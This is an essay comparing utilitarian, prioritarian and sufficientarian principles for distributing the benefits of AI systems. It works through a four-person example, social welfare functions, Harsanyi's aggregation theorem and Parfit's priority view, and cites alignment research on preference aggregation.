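# Threshold versus priority principles for distributing the benefits of powerful AI

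## The choice, the terms and an example

Distributive ethics is the part of moral philosophy about how to divide benefits and burdens among people. Three of its main principles concern well-being, meaning how well a person's life goes. On the total view, or utilitarianism, the best distribution is the one with the greatest sum of well-being. On the priority view, or prioritarianism, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. On the sufficiency view, or sufficientarianism, it matters most that everyone reaches a threshold, the level of well-being that counts as enough. Philosophers and economists have argued over these principles for decades, usually with taxes, medicine or foreign aid in mind.

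The argument has a new application in artificial intelligence, because one AI system may advise millions of people, ration something scarce among them, or earn income to which many of them have some claim. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call a system directly aligned when it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned when it pursues the goals of society, taking into account everyone it affects. In one of their examples, a developer builds a recommendation model to maximize engagement on a social network. The model succeeds, but political polarization rises sharply, and the developer carries on anyway. Telling the system to count everyone it affects doesn't specify how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. We therefore still have to decide which distribution a system should aim at when it serves many people whose interests conflict.

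### Three plans for four people

Suppose an AI system can carry out one of three plans. Each affects the same four people and nobody else, and the numbers give each person's lifetime well-being.

| Plan | First person | Second person | Third person | Fourth person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 16 | 36 | 144 | 200 |
| B | 16 | 36 | 49 | 64 | 165 |
| C | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 100 |

No plan is best for everyone. The first person does best under C, the second and third under B, and the fourth, by far, under A.

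Each of the three views can favour a different plan. The total view favours A, because 200 is the largest sum. Moving from A to B gives the first three people 45 more units in total and takes 80 from the fourth, so a priority view favours B over A if it gives enough extra weight to gains to the worse off. A sufficiency view can favour C if 25 is enough, because only C would then give all four people enough. The total view can only favour A here, but the other two views' choices depend on the weighting and the threshold. A priority view that gave the worse off only slightly more weight would still favour A, and one that gave them far more weight would favour C. If 16 were enough, B and C would both give everyone enough.

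### Where a rule can enter

A threshold or priority rule can be part of the goal an AI system acts on, the way its training combines people's preferences, or the institutions that divide the income it earns.

The most direct route is through the goal a system is given. Korinek and Balwit point out that developers already train systems to maximize a number, so a formula that scores outcomes for society as a whole is an obviously appealing target. They also warn that a bad formula will do harm even when its designers mean well, and that the usual formulas may leave out duties that people think important. Developers more commonly have in mind instructions such as "follow human intentions" and "be helpful, honest and harmless", but Gabriel and Geoff Keeling (2025) argue in *A Matter of Principle?* that these give too little guidance when a system deals with several parties. Each of the three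 plans, for example, is the most helpful one for somebody, so an instruction to be helpful does not determine which to choose. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Gabriel goes further and holds that norms of justice apply directly to some AI systems, with particular attention to their effect on the worst-off members of society.

If a developer doesn't specify a rule, a model's judgements may not follow a consistent one. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave language models the questions that an earlier study had put to 150 people. In each question, four individuals divide ten items, and the respondent says whether its own share is acceptable or whether it would rather swap. The models' answers matched those of the corresponding people 55 to 67 percent of the time, while random answers would match about half the time. Three models reasoned from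 different criteria depending on how the question was posed. When a model knew only its own bundle and had to say whether the share was acceptable, it mostly checked whether it had a quarter of the total value. When it saw every bundle and could swap, it reasoned about its own payoff. These judgements concern the respondent's own share, so they are only indirect evidence of how a model would divide things among other people.

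Training is the less visible route. In preference-based training, people compare a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model toward the answers they prefer. Any method that combines many people's comparisons into one signal also settles conflicts among them. If the four people in the example vote on the plans out of self-interest, B beats each of the other two by three votes to one, without anyone comparing the size of a gain with the size of a loss. The votes would be the same if plan A gave the fourth person 14,400 instead of 144. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues more generally that maximizing the approval of a pool of raters aligns a system with that procedure, which may or may not be just.

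Institutions can apply a distribution rule after an AI system has produced benefits, whatever the system's own goal. Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (June 2026), proposed a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest American AI companies, payable in shares to a public fund. A 5 percent annual dividend would at first pay everyone in the United States the same amount, a little over $1,000. Later, if the companies keep growing, the fund's wealth could secure a decent standard of living for all, including health care, education and housing. The plan starts with equal shares and moves toward a threshold. Company statements are vaguer. WBOC's *Anthropic AI Disruptions* reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the challenge would be "finding a way for everyone to share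 in the benefits". All three plans in the example fit that description, because each gives everyone some share.

The rules at these points need not match. A company could run a system purely for profit while a tax on that profit pays for a guaranteed minimum. A system could also have an accurate goal and be open to inspection, yet still serve one group at the expense of another. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) treats this as a failure in its own right and concludes that alignment is a matter of governance, in which the people affected must be able to contest the objective. That seems right but incomplete, because people who contest an objective still need some idea of which distribution would be better.

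### What the numbers assume

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) explains that well-being numbers can be used to compare both levels and differences. Under plan A, the first person's level, 4, is lower than the second's, 16. A move from A to B benefits the third person slightly more than the first, by 13 rather than 12. The total view requires only the differences, while a rule based solely on the position of the worst-off person requires only the levels. The priority view requires both, because the weight of a benefit depends on its size and on how well off the recipient is. The sufficiency view requires at least knowing who is below the threshold.

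Many economists have doubted that anyone can make such comparisons. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, "utility" meant satisfaction, which a person can have more or less of. According to *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, after the 1930s it usually meant only the order of a person's preferences. If a higher utility for tea than for coffee means only that someone prefers tea, it gives no amount to compare with another person's utility.

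However, Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, notes that without comparisons of well-being between people, all Pareto-efficient outcomes count as equally desirable. An outcome is Pareto-efficient when nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. If A, B and C are the only options, all three are Pareto-efficient, so there is no basis for choosing among them. Voting on rankings does not solve this problem in general. With three voters and three options, majorities can prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Korinek and Balwit recall Kenneth Arrow's proof that, under some modest-looking conditions, the only method that always turns individual rankings into a consistent social ranking is to let one person dictate it.

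Pivato proposes working with approximate comparisons, which is closer to what people do in ordinary life. A parent who must choose between what two children want has to guess which of them would gain more, and Friedman, in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, observes that people do make such comparisons, though not very well. Some choices need more precision than others. In the example, the total view favours A over B because 80 is more than 45. If the first three people's units were worth 1.8 times as much as the fourth person's, it would favour B instead. Its preference for A over C would stay the same even with a much larger error.

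A subtler difficulty is whether the total and priority views differ at all. Suppose someone replaces every well-being number with its square root, so that 25 becomes 5 and 100 becomes 10. The square root rises ever more slowly, so adding up the new numbers gives extra weight to people who are worse off on the old scale. The priority view may then seem to be the total view on a different scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the reply that the two scales give different sizes for the same benefits. On the old scale, going from 25 to 100 is three times as large a benefit as going from 0 to 25, while on the new one the two are equal. Which scale is right is a question about people's lives, and we have to answer it before deciding how to distribute anything. Someone who picks a scale to get a favoured ranking is presenting a moral choice as a measurement. The reply is convincing,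 but it leaves both views needing a measure of well-being that can be justified independently of the rankings it produces.

### Well-being and resources

Well-being is different from money and other resources, and many disputes that seem to be about priority are really about how much well-being a resource produces. Suppose that each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being. Then $10,000 does about eleven times as much for someone who earns $10,000 as for someone who earns $160,000. A utilitarian with no special concern for the worse off would give the money to the poorer person, because it produces more well-being. An equal payment, such as the one in Sanders's bill, also adds most to the well-being of those who have least. The total view usually favors the poorer person, but not always, since a poor person with a severe illness may get less out of a given sum than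 a healthy, richer one.

Formulas that skip the conversion give a quite different result. Korinek and Balwit describe the case in which every extra unit of consumption adds the same amount to utility, whoever consumes it. Maximizing the sum of utility then means maximizing total consumption, regardless of who gets it. The book *Prioritarianism in Practice* avoids this by using well-being numbers that are comparable between people, which benefit-cost analysis does not use.

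The same confusion can affect tests of AI systems. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, had 20 language models assign tasks to 12 recipients, which were smaller models of unequal ability. They measured efficiency by successful answers relative to cost, and fairness by how evenly the tasks were spread. Most of the models favoured output at the expense of equality, which Shi and colleagues call utilitarian. That label is only loosely accurate, because the test uses tasks as a stand-in for welfare and doesn't record whether a tenth task is worth less to its recipient than a first task is to someone who has had none. If it is worth less, the total view calls for more spreading than output alone would justify. The models also weren't especially good at producing output. The best model scored 69 on efficiency, while a simple rule that picked from the recipients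 with the best record so far scored 122.

The figures in the three plans have already been through this conversion. The 144 in plan A therefore measures how well the fourth person's life is assumed to go, and anyone who dislikes the plan because nobody could have much use for 144 is thinking of dollars.

### Social welfare functions and three conditions

A social welfare function is a formula that combines everyone's well-being into one score for ranking outcomes from best to worst. The simplest is the sum, which scores the plans at 200, 165 and 100. Another uses the worst-off person's well-being as the score. The priority view's formula adjusts each person's number using a curve that rises ever more slowly, then adds the results. Three conditions help distinguish such formulas.

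The Pigou-Dalton condition concerns pure transfers, in which one person gains exactly the well-being that another loses. Such a transfer from a better-off to a worse-off person is an improvement if it shrinks the gap between them and affects nobody else. For example, moving 10 units from the fourth person to the first in plan B, (16, 36, 49, 64), gives (26, 36, 49, 54), which the condition ranks higher. The total view is indifferent because the total is 165 both times. The condition does not rank plan A against plan B, because moving from A to B takes 80 units from the fourth person and gives the others only 45.

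Separability requires that the ranking of two outcomes not depend on the levels of people whom the choice leaves unaffected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates a failure with three people. In the first outcome Able has 50 and Baker has 100, and in the second Able has 54 and Baker has 90. Rick's level is the same in both. One formula multiplies the lowest level by three, the middle one by two and the highest by one, then adds the results. If Rick is at 70, the scores are 390 and 392, so the second outcome is better. If Rick is at 10, they are 230 and 228, so the first is better. The formula violates separability because its ranking depends on Rick's level, which the choice doesn't affect. Under a plain sum, the first outcome is better by 6 whatever Rick's level is.

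Continuity requires that if one outcome is strictly better than another, it stays better after any small enough change in everyone's well-being. A rule that counts how many people have at least 25 units of well-being violates this. It ranks (25, 25) above (24, 60) because two people reach 25 in the first outcome and only one does in the second. If each person in the first outcome loses any amount, however small, neither reaches 25 and the ranking reverses.

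The total view meets separability and continuity but fails Pigou-Dalton, and the priority view meets all three. The sufficiency view, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, meets only separability. It fails Pigou-Dalton because it is indifferent to a transfer between two people who both have enough, and it fails continuity because it puts the smallest gain to someone below the threshold ahead of any gain, however large, to people already over it.

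## Maximizing the total

The total view fails the Pigou-Dalton condition, and its defenders don't regard this as a defect. If ten units of well-being are worth the same to whoever receives them, giving extra weight to one person's ten units means giving less weight to another's. The philosopher R. M. Hare, quoted in the online textbook article *Separateness of Persons*, held that equal concern for people means giving equal weight to their interests, and that utilitarianism requires this.

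On this view plan A is the best of the three, even though everything it adds to plan B goes to the person who already has most. Adding 80 units to one person's life under plan B would bring the total to 245 whether the first person received them or the fourth. The inequality of plan A does not count against it either, since a plan with 50 for each person would be exactly as good.

The classical utilitarians said little about why adding up was the right method. Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Jeremy Bentham told readers to sum the good and bad tendencies of an act but gave no argument for summing, and that John Stuart Mill wasn't explicit that he was summing. The arguments came later, mostly from economists.

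### Comparing gains with losses

The shortest argument for the total view begins with conflicts between two people. Suppose one person is better off in outcome X, another is better off in outcome Y, and the choice affects nobody else. Under the Difference Comparison axiom, X is at least as good as Y if and only if the first person's gain from X is at least as large as the second person's loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that only the total view meets this axiom among views that rank outcomes by well-being alone, treat people alike, and count it as an improvement when someone gains and nobody loses.

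Plans A and B show why. Moving 20 units from the fourth person in plan A, (4, 16, 36, 144), to the second, 13 to the third and 47 to the first gives (51, 36, 49, 64). In each move one person gains exactly what another loses, so by the axiom the result is neither better nor worse than plan A. It matches plan B except that the first person has 51 units instead of 16, so it is better than plan B, and plan A must therefore be better than plan B too. The same method works for any two outcomes with different totals.

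The argument is valid, but it won't persuade many people who don't already hold the total view. Anyone who accepts the Pigou-Dalton condition will say the first move, which takes 20 units from someone with 144 and gives them to someone with 16, was an improvement.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, reached a sum from premises that don't mention the size of anyone's gain. They concern prospects, meaning lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. In Greaves's statement of the theorem there are three premises:

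- For each person, the ranking of prospects by how good they are for that person obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The ranking of prospects by how good they are overall obeys the same axioms.
- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This is ex ante Pareto.

The axioms require a ranking to be complete and transitive. They also require that mixing the same chance of a third prospect into two others never changes which is better, and that no outcome be so good or bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else. A ranking that meets them can be written as an expected utility: each outcome gets a number, and the value of a prospect is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability. The theorem's conclusion is that overall value is then a weighted sum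 of individual utilities,

V = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

where each u is one person's utility and each w is a fixed positive weight.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) proves this for two people, Ann and Bob, who are sharing fruit. Both like bananas most and coconuts least, so a banana has a utility of 1 for each of them and a coconut has 0. Suppose an apple is exactly as good for Ann as a 60 percent chance of a banana and a 40 percent chance of a coconut, so its utility for her is 0.6. Suppose a strawberry likewise has a utility of 0.8 for Bob. On the overall scale, two bananas score 1 and two coconuts score 0. Suppose also that one banana and one coconut score 0.5, whoever gets the banana. The question is what an apple for Ann and a strawberry for Bob score overall.

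1. If Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, only Ann's prospects matter. By ex ante Pareto, an apple for Ann is then as good overall as a 60 percent chance of a banana for Ann, which scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Likewise, a strawberry for Bob and a coconut for Ann score 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.
2. Now compare two coin flips. In one, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the other, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob a coconut, while tails gives Bob the strawberry and Ann a coconut. Each person has the same chances in both flips, so by ex ante Pareto the flips are equally good overall.
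3. The flip in which only one of them wins is worth half of 0.3 plus half of 0.4, or 0.35. The flip in which they win or lose together must also be worth 0.35. Two coconuts are worth nothing, so the apple and the strawberry together are worth 0.7, the sum of 0.3 and 0.4.

Someone who cares about equality should reject the argument at the step that compares the coin flips. One flip keeps Ann and Bob roughly equal however the coin lands, while the other always leaves one of them with a coconut. Under ex ante Pareto, this difference is irrelevant because each person's own chances are the same in both flips.

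The theorem thereby turns ex ante Pareto into an argument against rival views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two people, Carlie and Dave, who face a coin flip that gives one of them 80 and the other 20. Suppose the alternative is 49 each for certain. The flip gives each of them an expected well-being of 50, so if expected well-being measures how good a prospect is for someone, the flip is better for both. It is also better on the total view, since its total is 100 rather than 98. But under a rule that ranks 49 each above an 80–20 split, both possible results of the flip are worse than the certain 49s. Following that rule means either rejecting a prospect that is better for both people or choosing a gamble whose every result is worse by the rule's own ranking. Every rule except the total view leads to this choice in some cases.

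That advantage is real but less decisive than it looks. We know before the coin lands that somebody will end up with 20, but we can't tell this from either Carlie's or Dave's prospects alone. The encyclopedia's defence of the priority view is that any rule favouring pure transfers to the worse off will run into the same conflict, and that the total view avoids it only because it is indifferent to such transfers. Which side of the conflict a priority rule should give up is a separate problem.

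The theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities, as *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out. Without that assumption, two people may both welcome a bet only because they disagree about the odds. Greaves cites the argument that we should defer to people about their tastes but not about matters of fact.

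### What the theorem leaves open

Harsanyi's premises don't fix the weights. The banana example above weighted Ann and Bob equally, but weights of 0.9 for Ann and 0.1 for Bob would also satisfy every premise. Harsanyi's original version allowed negative weights too, because it required only that the overall ranking be indifferent between two options whenever everyone is. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives* deliberately adopts this weaker condition. Under it, if everyone but a sociopath is indifferent between two options, a system may prefer the one the sociopath likes less.

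Gustafsson and Kowalczyk get equal weights by adding a principle of impartiality, on which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. This principle requires comparing levels between people. Peitler and Schlag avoid such comparisons in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2024). They set each person's worst option to 0 and best option to 1, then add the results. If utility is linear in well-being, the three plans total about 1.46 for A, 2.90 for B and 1.45 for C. Plan B now has by far the highest total, because the first person's range of 21 units counts for as much as the fourth person's range of 119.

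The result can depend heavily on which options set the scale. Peitler and Schlag borrow a case in which one option gives four children 1,001 toys each and leaves a fifth to die, while the other gives the four 1,000 toys each and cures the fifth. If these two options set the scale, each child's preference counts as one full unit, and the option with the extra toys wins by four to one. Peitler and Schlag also offer a version that sets the scale by everything that could happen, including the death of each of the other children, so the extra toy counts for almost nothing.

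A deeper problem is that the utilities in the theorem may not measure well-being. They come from comparing gambles, and the economist Amartya Sen objected that nothing in the proof connects them to how well a life goes. Suppose we have an independent measure of well-being, and that five units for certain are better for a person than an even chance of ten or nothing. That person's utility then rises more slowly as well-being increases. If this is true of everyone, the theorem ranks giving two people five units each above giving one of them ten and the other none, as the priority view would. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk conclude that the theorem links our attitudes to inequality and to risk. It yields the total view only if a prospect is better for someone exactly when its expected well-being is higher, an assumption they call Bernoulli's Hypothesis. They grant that this looks implausible at first,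 since it implies that staking all of one's well-being on an even chance of double or nothing is just as good as keeping it.

Greaves defends Harsanyi by denying that "well-being" named one definite quantity before decision theory. Similarly, there is no fact about whether one box is twice the size of another until we settle whether "size" means the length of its sides or its volume. Gambles give us one reasonable way to define differences in well-being, and on the resulting scale the total view is true. This is a good reply to anyone who has no other measure in mind, but there are other candidates. For example, we can ask whether one change would improve a person's life more than another, without mentioning risk. If such questions have answers, Sen's objection stands. The theorem is therefore a strong argument for adding up some function of each person's well-being, and against a rule based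 only on the worst-off person. It is a much weaker argument for choosing the total view over the priority view.

### One life and many lives

The best-known objection to the total view is that it treats a society like one person. John Rawls made this objection in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), writing that "Utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons." Going to the dentist is sensible because the person who suffers now benefits later. But in a move from plan B to plan A, the first three people lose and somebody else gains.

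Robert Nozick's version of the complaint is that a person who makes a sacrifice for somebody else gets nothing back for it. *Separateness of Persons* answers that the people who would benefit are separate individuals too, each with only one life, and that anyone who supports taxing the rich to help the poor already accepts some uncompensated losses. In the example, the first three people get nothing in return for the 45 units they lose when we move from B to A, and the fourth gets nothing for the 80 lost when we move back. A ban on uncompensated losses would rule out both moves, so we can't use it to decide which plan to choose in the first place.

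Another version of the objection is that the total view makes people interchangeable. Chappell, in *Value Receptacles*, imagines Connie, who has enough antivenom to save only one of two poison victims. Connie sees that the total will be the same either way and feels indifferent, as if choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. Chappell agrees that something is wrong with Connie but denies that utilitarianism is to blame. A utilitarian can hold that each person's welfare is a distinct good, worth wanting for that person's sake. Connie should then feel torn and regret the loss of whichever victim dies. Chappell (2018) reports in *Constitutive Instrumentality* that the philosopher Seth Lazar called the view Chappell rejects a straw man, because aggregate well-being just is everyone's individual well-being taken together. Chappell's reply shows that a utilitarian needn't treat people as interchangeable,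 but a utilitarian who feels sorry for the first three people still picks plan A.

The objection is strongest when many small benefits outweigh one great harm. In T. M. Scanlon's example, Jones is in severe pain in a television transmitter room, and rescuing him would interrupt a football match that a huge audience is enjoying. Most people would rescue him however large the audience, but on the total view a large enough audience would justify not interrupting the match. Derek Parfit replied that refusing to add up small benefits leads to worse results. Suppose we would rather give one person an extra year of life than give any number of others an extra minute each. In a community of just over a million people, making that choice once for each person gives everyone one more year, whereas choosing the minutes every time would have given everyone about two. Parfit suggested that we should help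 Jones because he is so much worse off than the viewers. This defends adding up small benefits, but only by giving priority to the worse off, which the total view doesn't allow.

The separateness of persons doesn't favor any particular alternative to maximizing the total. *The Separateness of Persons and Liberal Theory* observes that Rawls and Nozick both started from it and arrived at very different theories. Chappell argues, in *Separate people have independent value*, that only views that add up gains and losses across people fully respect it, because five people tortured to death are five separate tragedies. Someone who prefers plan B still needs a reason to count the first person's gain for more than its size.

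### One objective for an AI system

Harsanyi's theorem appeals to designers of AI systems because it combines many people's conflicting goals into one consistent objective. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) set out the usual argument in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. If the system and all the people it serves obey the expected-utility axioms, and the system prefers whatever everyone prefers, then it must maximize a weighted sum of their utilities, which leaves the designer only the weights to choose.

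A sum is also convenient to compute. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) cites Harsanyi to justify using one. It describes each person's preferences as a list of numbers, one for each feature of the system's possible actions, and summarizes a model's overall effect in a list of the same length. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives that person's welfare. Because total welfare is then a linear function of the model's effect, standard methods can find the best model. These methods still work if a designer limits the harm to any individual or adds a rule that protects the worst-off person, so ease of computation is a poor reason to prefer the plain sum.

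Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject aggregate preferences as the goal of alignment. The preferences people report to a developer may leave out things that matter. If most users say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, adding up their answers may serve their immediate welfare but ignores legal and moral considerations such as the copyright holders' claims. People may also find some options impossible to compare, in which case no utility function represents their preferences. Even with perfect information, working out the best plan for all of humanity would be computationally intractable. No developer has an incentive to build an impartial planner, and such a planner would concentrate enormous power.

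These criticisms differ in how much they damage the total view. The problem of incomparable options is less serious than it seems, because *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) derives a version of Harsanyi's result without assuming that every pair of options is comparable. In that version, overall value is still a sum of utilities, though the utilities are no longer single numbers and the ranking may leave some pairs of options undecided. The practical problems count against building a machine to maximize the total, but a utilitarian could accept them all. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues stress, the procedure a system follows is different from the standard for judging its results, and a system that never adds anything up might still produce the largest total.

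Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people a system affects should negotiate the norms it follows, and that nobody should be able to reasonably reject those norms. In the example, negotiators might well settle on plan B, the only plan that isn't the worst for anybody. But if the fourth person owned the system and could refuse to run it, that person could hold out for plan A. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a fair agreement may require a fair starting position, but deciding what makes a starting position fair again raises the question of how to weigh the four people's interests.

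## Giving priority to the worse off

The philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined a parent with two children, one healthy and the other with a painful disability. The family can move to a city, where the disabled child could get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. Nagel stipulated that the healthy child would gain substantially more from the suburb than the disabled child would from the city, but he still thought it more urgent to help the disabled child. Parfit (1995) added numbers to the case in *Equality or Priority?*.

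| | First child | Second child | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Suburb | 25 | 9 | 34 |

The total view favours the suburb, where the first child gains five units and the second loses only one. A parent who chooses the city needs a reason to count that one unit for more than the five. Parfit stipulates that every unit is an equal benefit, so rising from 99 to 100 helps a person as much as rising from 9 to 10. Without this stipulation, the city might do more good, and the case would not test whether the second child's one unit should count for more.

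Parfit's reason is the priority view: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." A utilitarian helps badly off people first when they are easier to help, but on the priority view it can be right to help them first even when they are harder to help.

### Absolute levels and levelling down

Nagel called moving to the city an egalitarian decision. But Parfit suspected that Nagel would find it just as urgent to help the disabled child if there were no healthy sibling. If so, the urgency can't come from the gap between the children. Parfit compares being badly off to living high in the mountains, where people find it harder to breathe and would struggle just as much if nobody lived below them. On the priority view, benefits to badly off people matter more because of how low their own level is, and would matter as much if nobody else were better off.

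This lets the priority view avoid Parfit's levelling-down objection to equality. If inequality is bad in itself, then removing it makes things better in one way, however it happens. Blinding everyone who can see would remove the inequality between the sighted and the blind without helping anyone who is blind. Most egalitarians would be horrified, because they also care about how well off people are, but the objection is that they must still find something good in the result. Some accept this. Parfit quotes the philosopher Larry Temkin, who thinks a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is, though Temkin wouldn't blind anybody. On the priority view, there is nothing good about blinding the sighted, since some people lose and nobody gains.

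Parfit thought the levelling-down objection had great force but wasn't decisive. Many people believe it would be better if an uncaught murderer suffered, even if the suffering did nobody any good. Anyone who believes that can't dismiss levelling down just because it benefits no one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reply that doesn't assume a change must benefit someone to be an improvement. Suppose four people fall from 3, 7, 10 and 15 to 1, 1, 5 and 5. The gaps between them have mostly shrunk, but the two worst-off people have lost most of what they had. Someone whose concern with distribution began with the badly off would find it hard to see this as progress of any kind.

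The priority view can also support many of the choices that make equality attractive. Parfit imagines a world in which half the people are at 100 and half at 200, and neither half knows that the other exists. Many of us would think it better if everyone were at 145, even though the average would fall from 150. The inequality has no bad effects here, so an egalitarian has to say it is bad in itself. A prioritarian can say that a gain of 45 for people at 100 matters more than a loss of 55 for people at 200.

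### How steep the curve should be

To rank outcomes we need to know how quickly the importance of a benefit declines as its recipient becomes better off. The standard formula applies a priority function, g, to each person's well-being and adds the results:

V = g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ).

The function always rises, because benefits are good, and it flattens as it rises, because they matter less at higher levels. With the square root as g, the three plans score as follows:

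- Plan A: 2 + 4 + 6 + 12 = 24
- Plan B: 4 + 6 + 7 + 8 = 25
- Plan C: 5 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 20

Moving from A to B raises the first three people's scores by 2, 2 and 1 and lowers the fourth person's by 4. The first three people's total gain of 45 units therefore outweighs the fourth person's loss of 80.

The square root belongs, apart from a constant factor, to a family of curves that economists often use:

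g(w) = w^(1−γ) / (1−γ),

with the logarithm of w taking over at γ = 1. The number γ (gamma) sets the steepness of the priority. If one person is four times as well off as another, a small benefit to the worse-off person counts 4^γ times as much as the same benefit to the other. At γ = 0 every benefit counts equally, which is the total view.

The raw scores aren't comparable between curves, so the table below converts them into what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls equally distributed equivalents. A plan's equivalent is the level that, if everyone had it, would make the outcome exactly as good as the plan's.

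| γ | Extra weight for someone a quarter as well off | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0 | 41.3 | 25.0 | A |
| 0.5 | 2 | 36.0 | 39.1 | 25.0 | B |
| 1 | 4 | 24.0 | 36.7 | 25.0 | B |
| 2 | 16 | 11.5 | 31.7 | 25.0 | B |
| 3 | 64 | 7.7 | 27.4 | 25.0 | B |
| 4 | 256 | 6.3 | 24.3 | 25.0 | C |

Plan B is best for any γ between roughly 0.4 and 3.7, so people who disagree widely about how much priority to give the worse off can still agree on it.

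In Nagel's case, favouring the city takes a stronger priority for the worse off, with γ above about 1.9. The square root gives the city 7.6 and the suburb 8, and the logarithm also favours the suburb. A parent could therefore accept the priority view and still move to the suburb. Parfit allows for this, because he holds that enough benefit to the better off can always outweigh a benefit to the worse off, and that we must use our judgement about how much is enough.

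One way to make that judgement is to consider transfers in which some of the benefit is lost. Adler (2013), in *The Pigou-Dalton Principle and the Structure of Distributive Justice*, calls the transfers in the Pigou-Dalton condition "non-leaky", because the recipient gains exactly what the other person loses. The choice of γ determines how much leakage is acceptable. If we take a small amount from someone four times as well off as the recipient, the transfer is worth making at γ = 1 as long as more than a quarter arrives. At γ = 2 a little over a sixteenth is enough, and at γ = 4 a little over one part in 256. Anyone who finds that last figure absurd has reason to be wary of arguing for plan C this way.

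Steep curves have a stranger consequence: one person's loss can be impossible to offset with any gain to another. Suppose two people each have 100 units, and γ is 2. If one of them falls to 50, no gain to the other can make up for it, because the curve flattens so quickly that all the possible gains above 100 count for no more than the loss of those 50 units. This is awkward for anyone who wants the priority view to justify moving to the city, since that justification requires a curve almost as steep. A different family of curves might handle both cases, but the choice would still be a moral one, because we can't work out how much more a benefit should count when the recipient is badly off by measuring how well people's lives go.

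These curves also require a meaningful zero. Adding 100 to everyone's level in every plan doesn't change the gains and losses or the total view's ranking. But the square root now gives plan A 48.3 and plan B 47.4, which reverses its earlier ranking. The first person now has 104 under plan A and no longer looks badly off compared with the fourth, who has 244. A prioritarian who uses these curves must therefore say what kind of life counts as zero, which a utilitarian comparing outcomes for a fixed group of people needn't do.

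### Priority and equality in the same formula

We can also read the same rankings as egalitarian. At γ = 0.5, multiplying the equivalents of plans A and B by four gives scores of about 144 and 156. Plan A's score is its total of 200 minus 56, and plan B's is its total of 165 minus about 9. We can treat the subtracted amounts as penalties for inequality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any ranking that depends only on well-being and meets the Pigou-Dalton and continuity conditions can take this form. *The Equivalence of Egalitarianism and Prioritarianism* goes further, arguing that a measure sensitive to inequality must also be more sensitive to changes for the worse off, and vice versa.

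Parfit's distinction then seems to be more about reasons than about rankings. Someone can choose plan B because it is more equal, or because the first person is so badly off under plan A, and we can't tell which from the formula. However, the two views rank some alternatives differently. Broome (2015), in *Equality versus Priority*, describes two alternatives that the priority view must count as equally good, while egalitarians must prefer one of them.

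In one coin flip, heads gives two people 10 units each and tails gives them 20 each. In another, one person gets 10 and the other gets 20 whichever way the coin lands. If we add up g for both people in each outcome and average the totals, both flips are worth g(10) + g(20). An egalitarian prefers the first flip, which always leaves the two people equal. Those who share that preference care about something the priority view leaves out.

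### Competing claims

The comparison with altitude explains the priority view but gives no reason to accept it. Adler (2016), in *Justice, Claims and Prioritarianism*, argues for the view from the separateness of persons, which critics of the total view also invoke. For Adler, each person has a claim to whichever of two outcomes is better for that person, and someone equally well off in both has no claim. If only two people have claims and the claims conflict, the outcome supported by the stronger claim is better.

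The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Iris and Juan to show how this leads to the Pigou-Dalton condition:

1. Iris is better off than Juan. A transfer would take some well-being from Iris and give Juan exactly as much, shrinking the gap between them and affecting nobody else.
2. Iris has a claim to the outcome without the transfer, and Juan has a claim to the outcome with it.
3. The strength of a claim can depend on how much the person stands to gain or lose, on how well off the person is, or on both. The amounts here are the same.
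4. If a person's level matters at all, it therefore decides the case, and it does so in favour of Juan, who is worse off.

A utilitarian can refuse to go beyond the third step by holding that only the amount matters. This is the Difference Comparison axiom, so the argument doesn't refute the total view. But anyone who thinks that being badly off strengthens a claim even slightly must accept the Pigou-Dalton condition. The argument doesn't assume that inequality is bad in itself.

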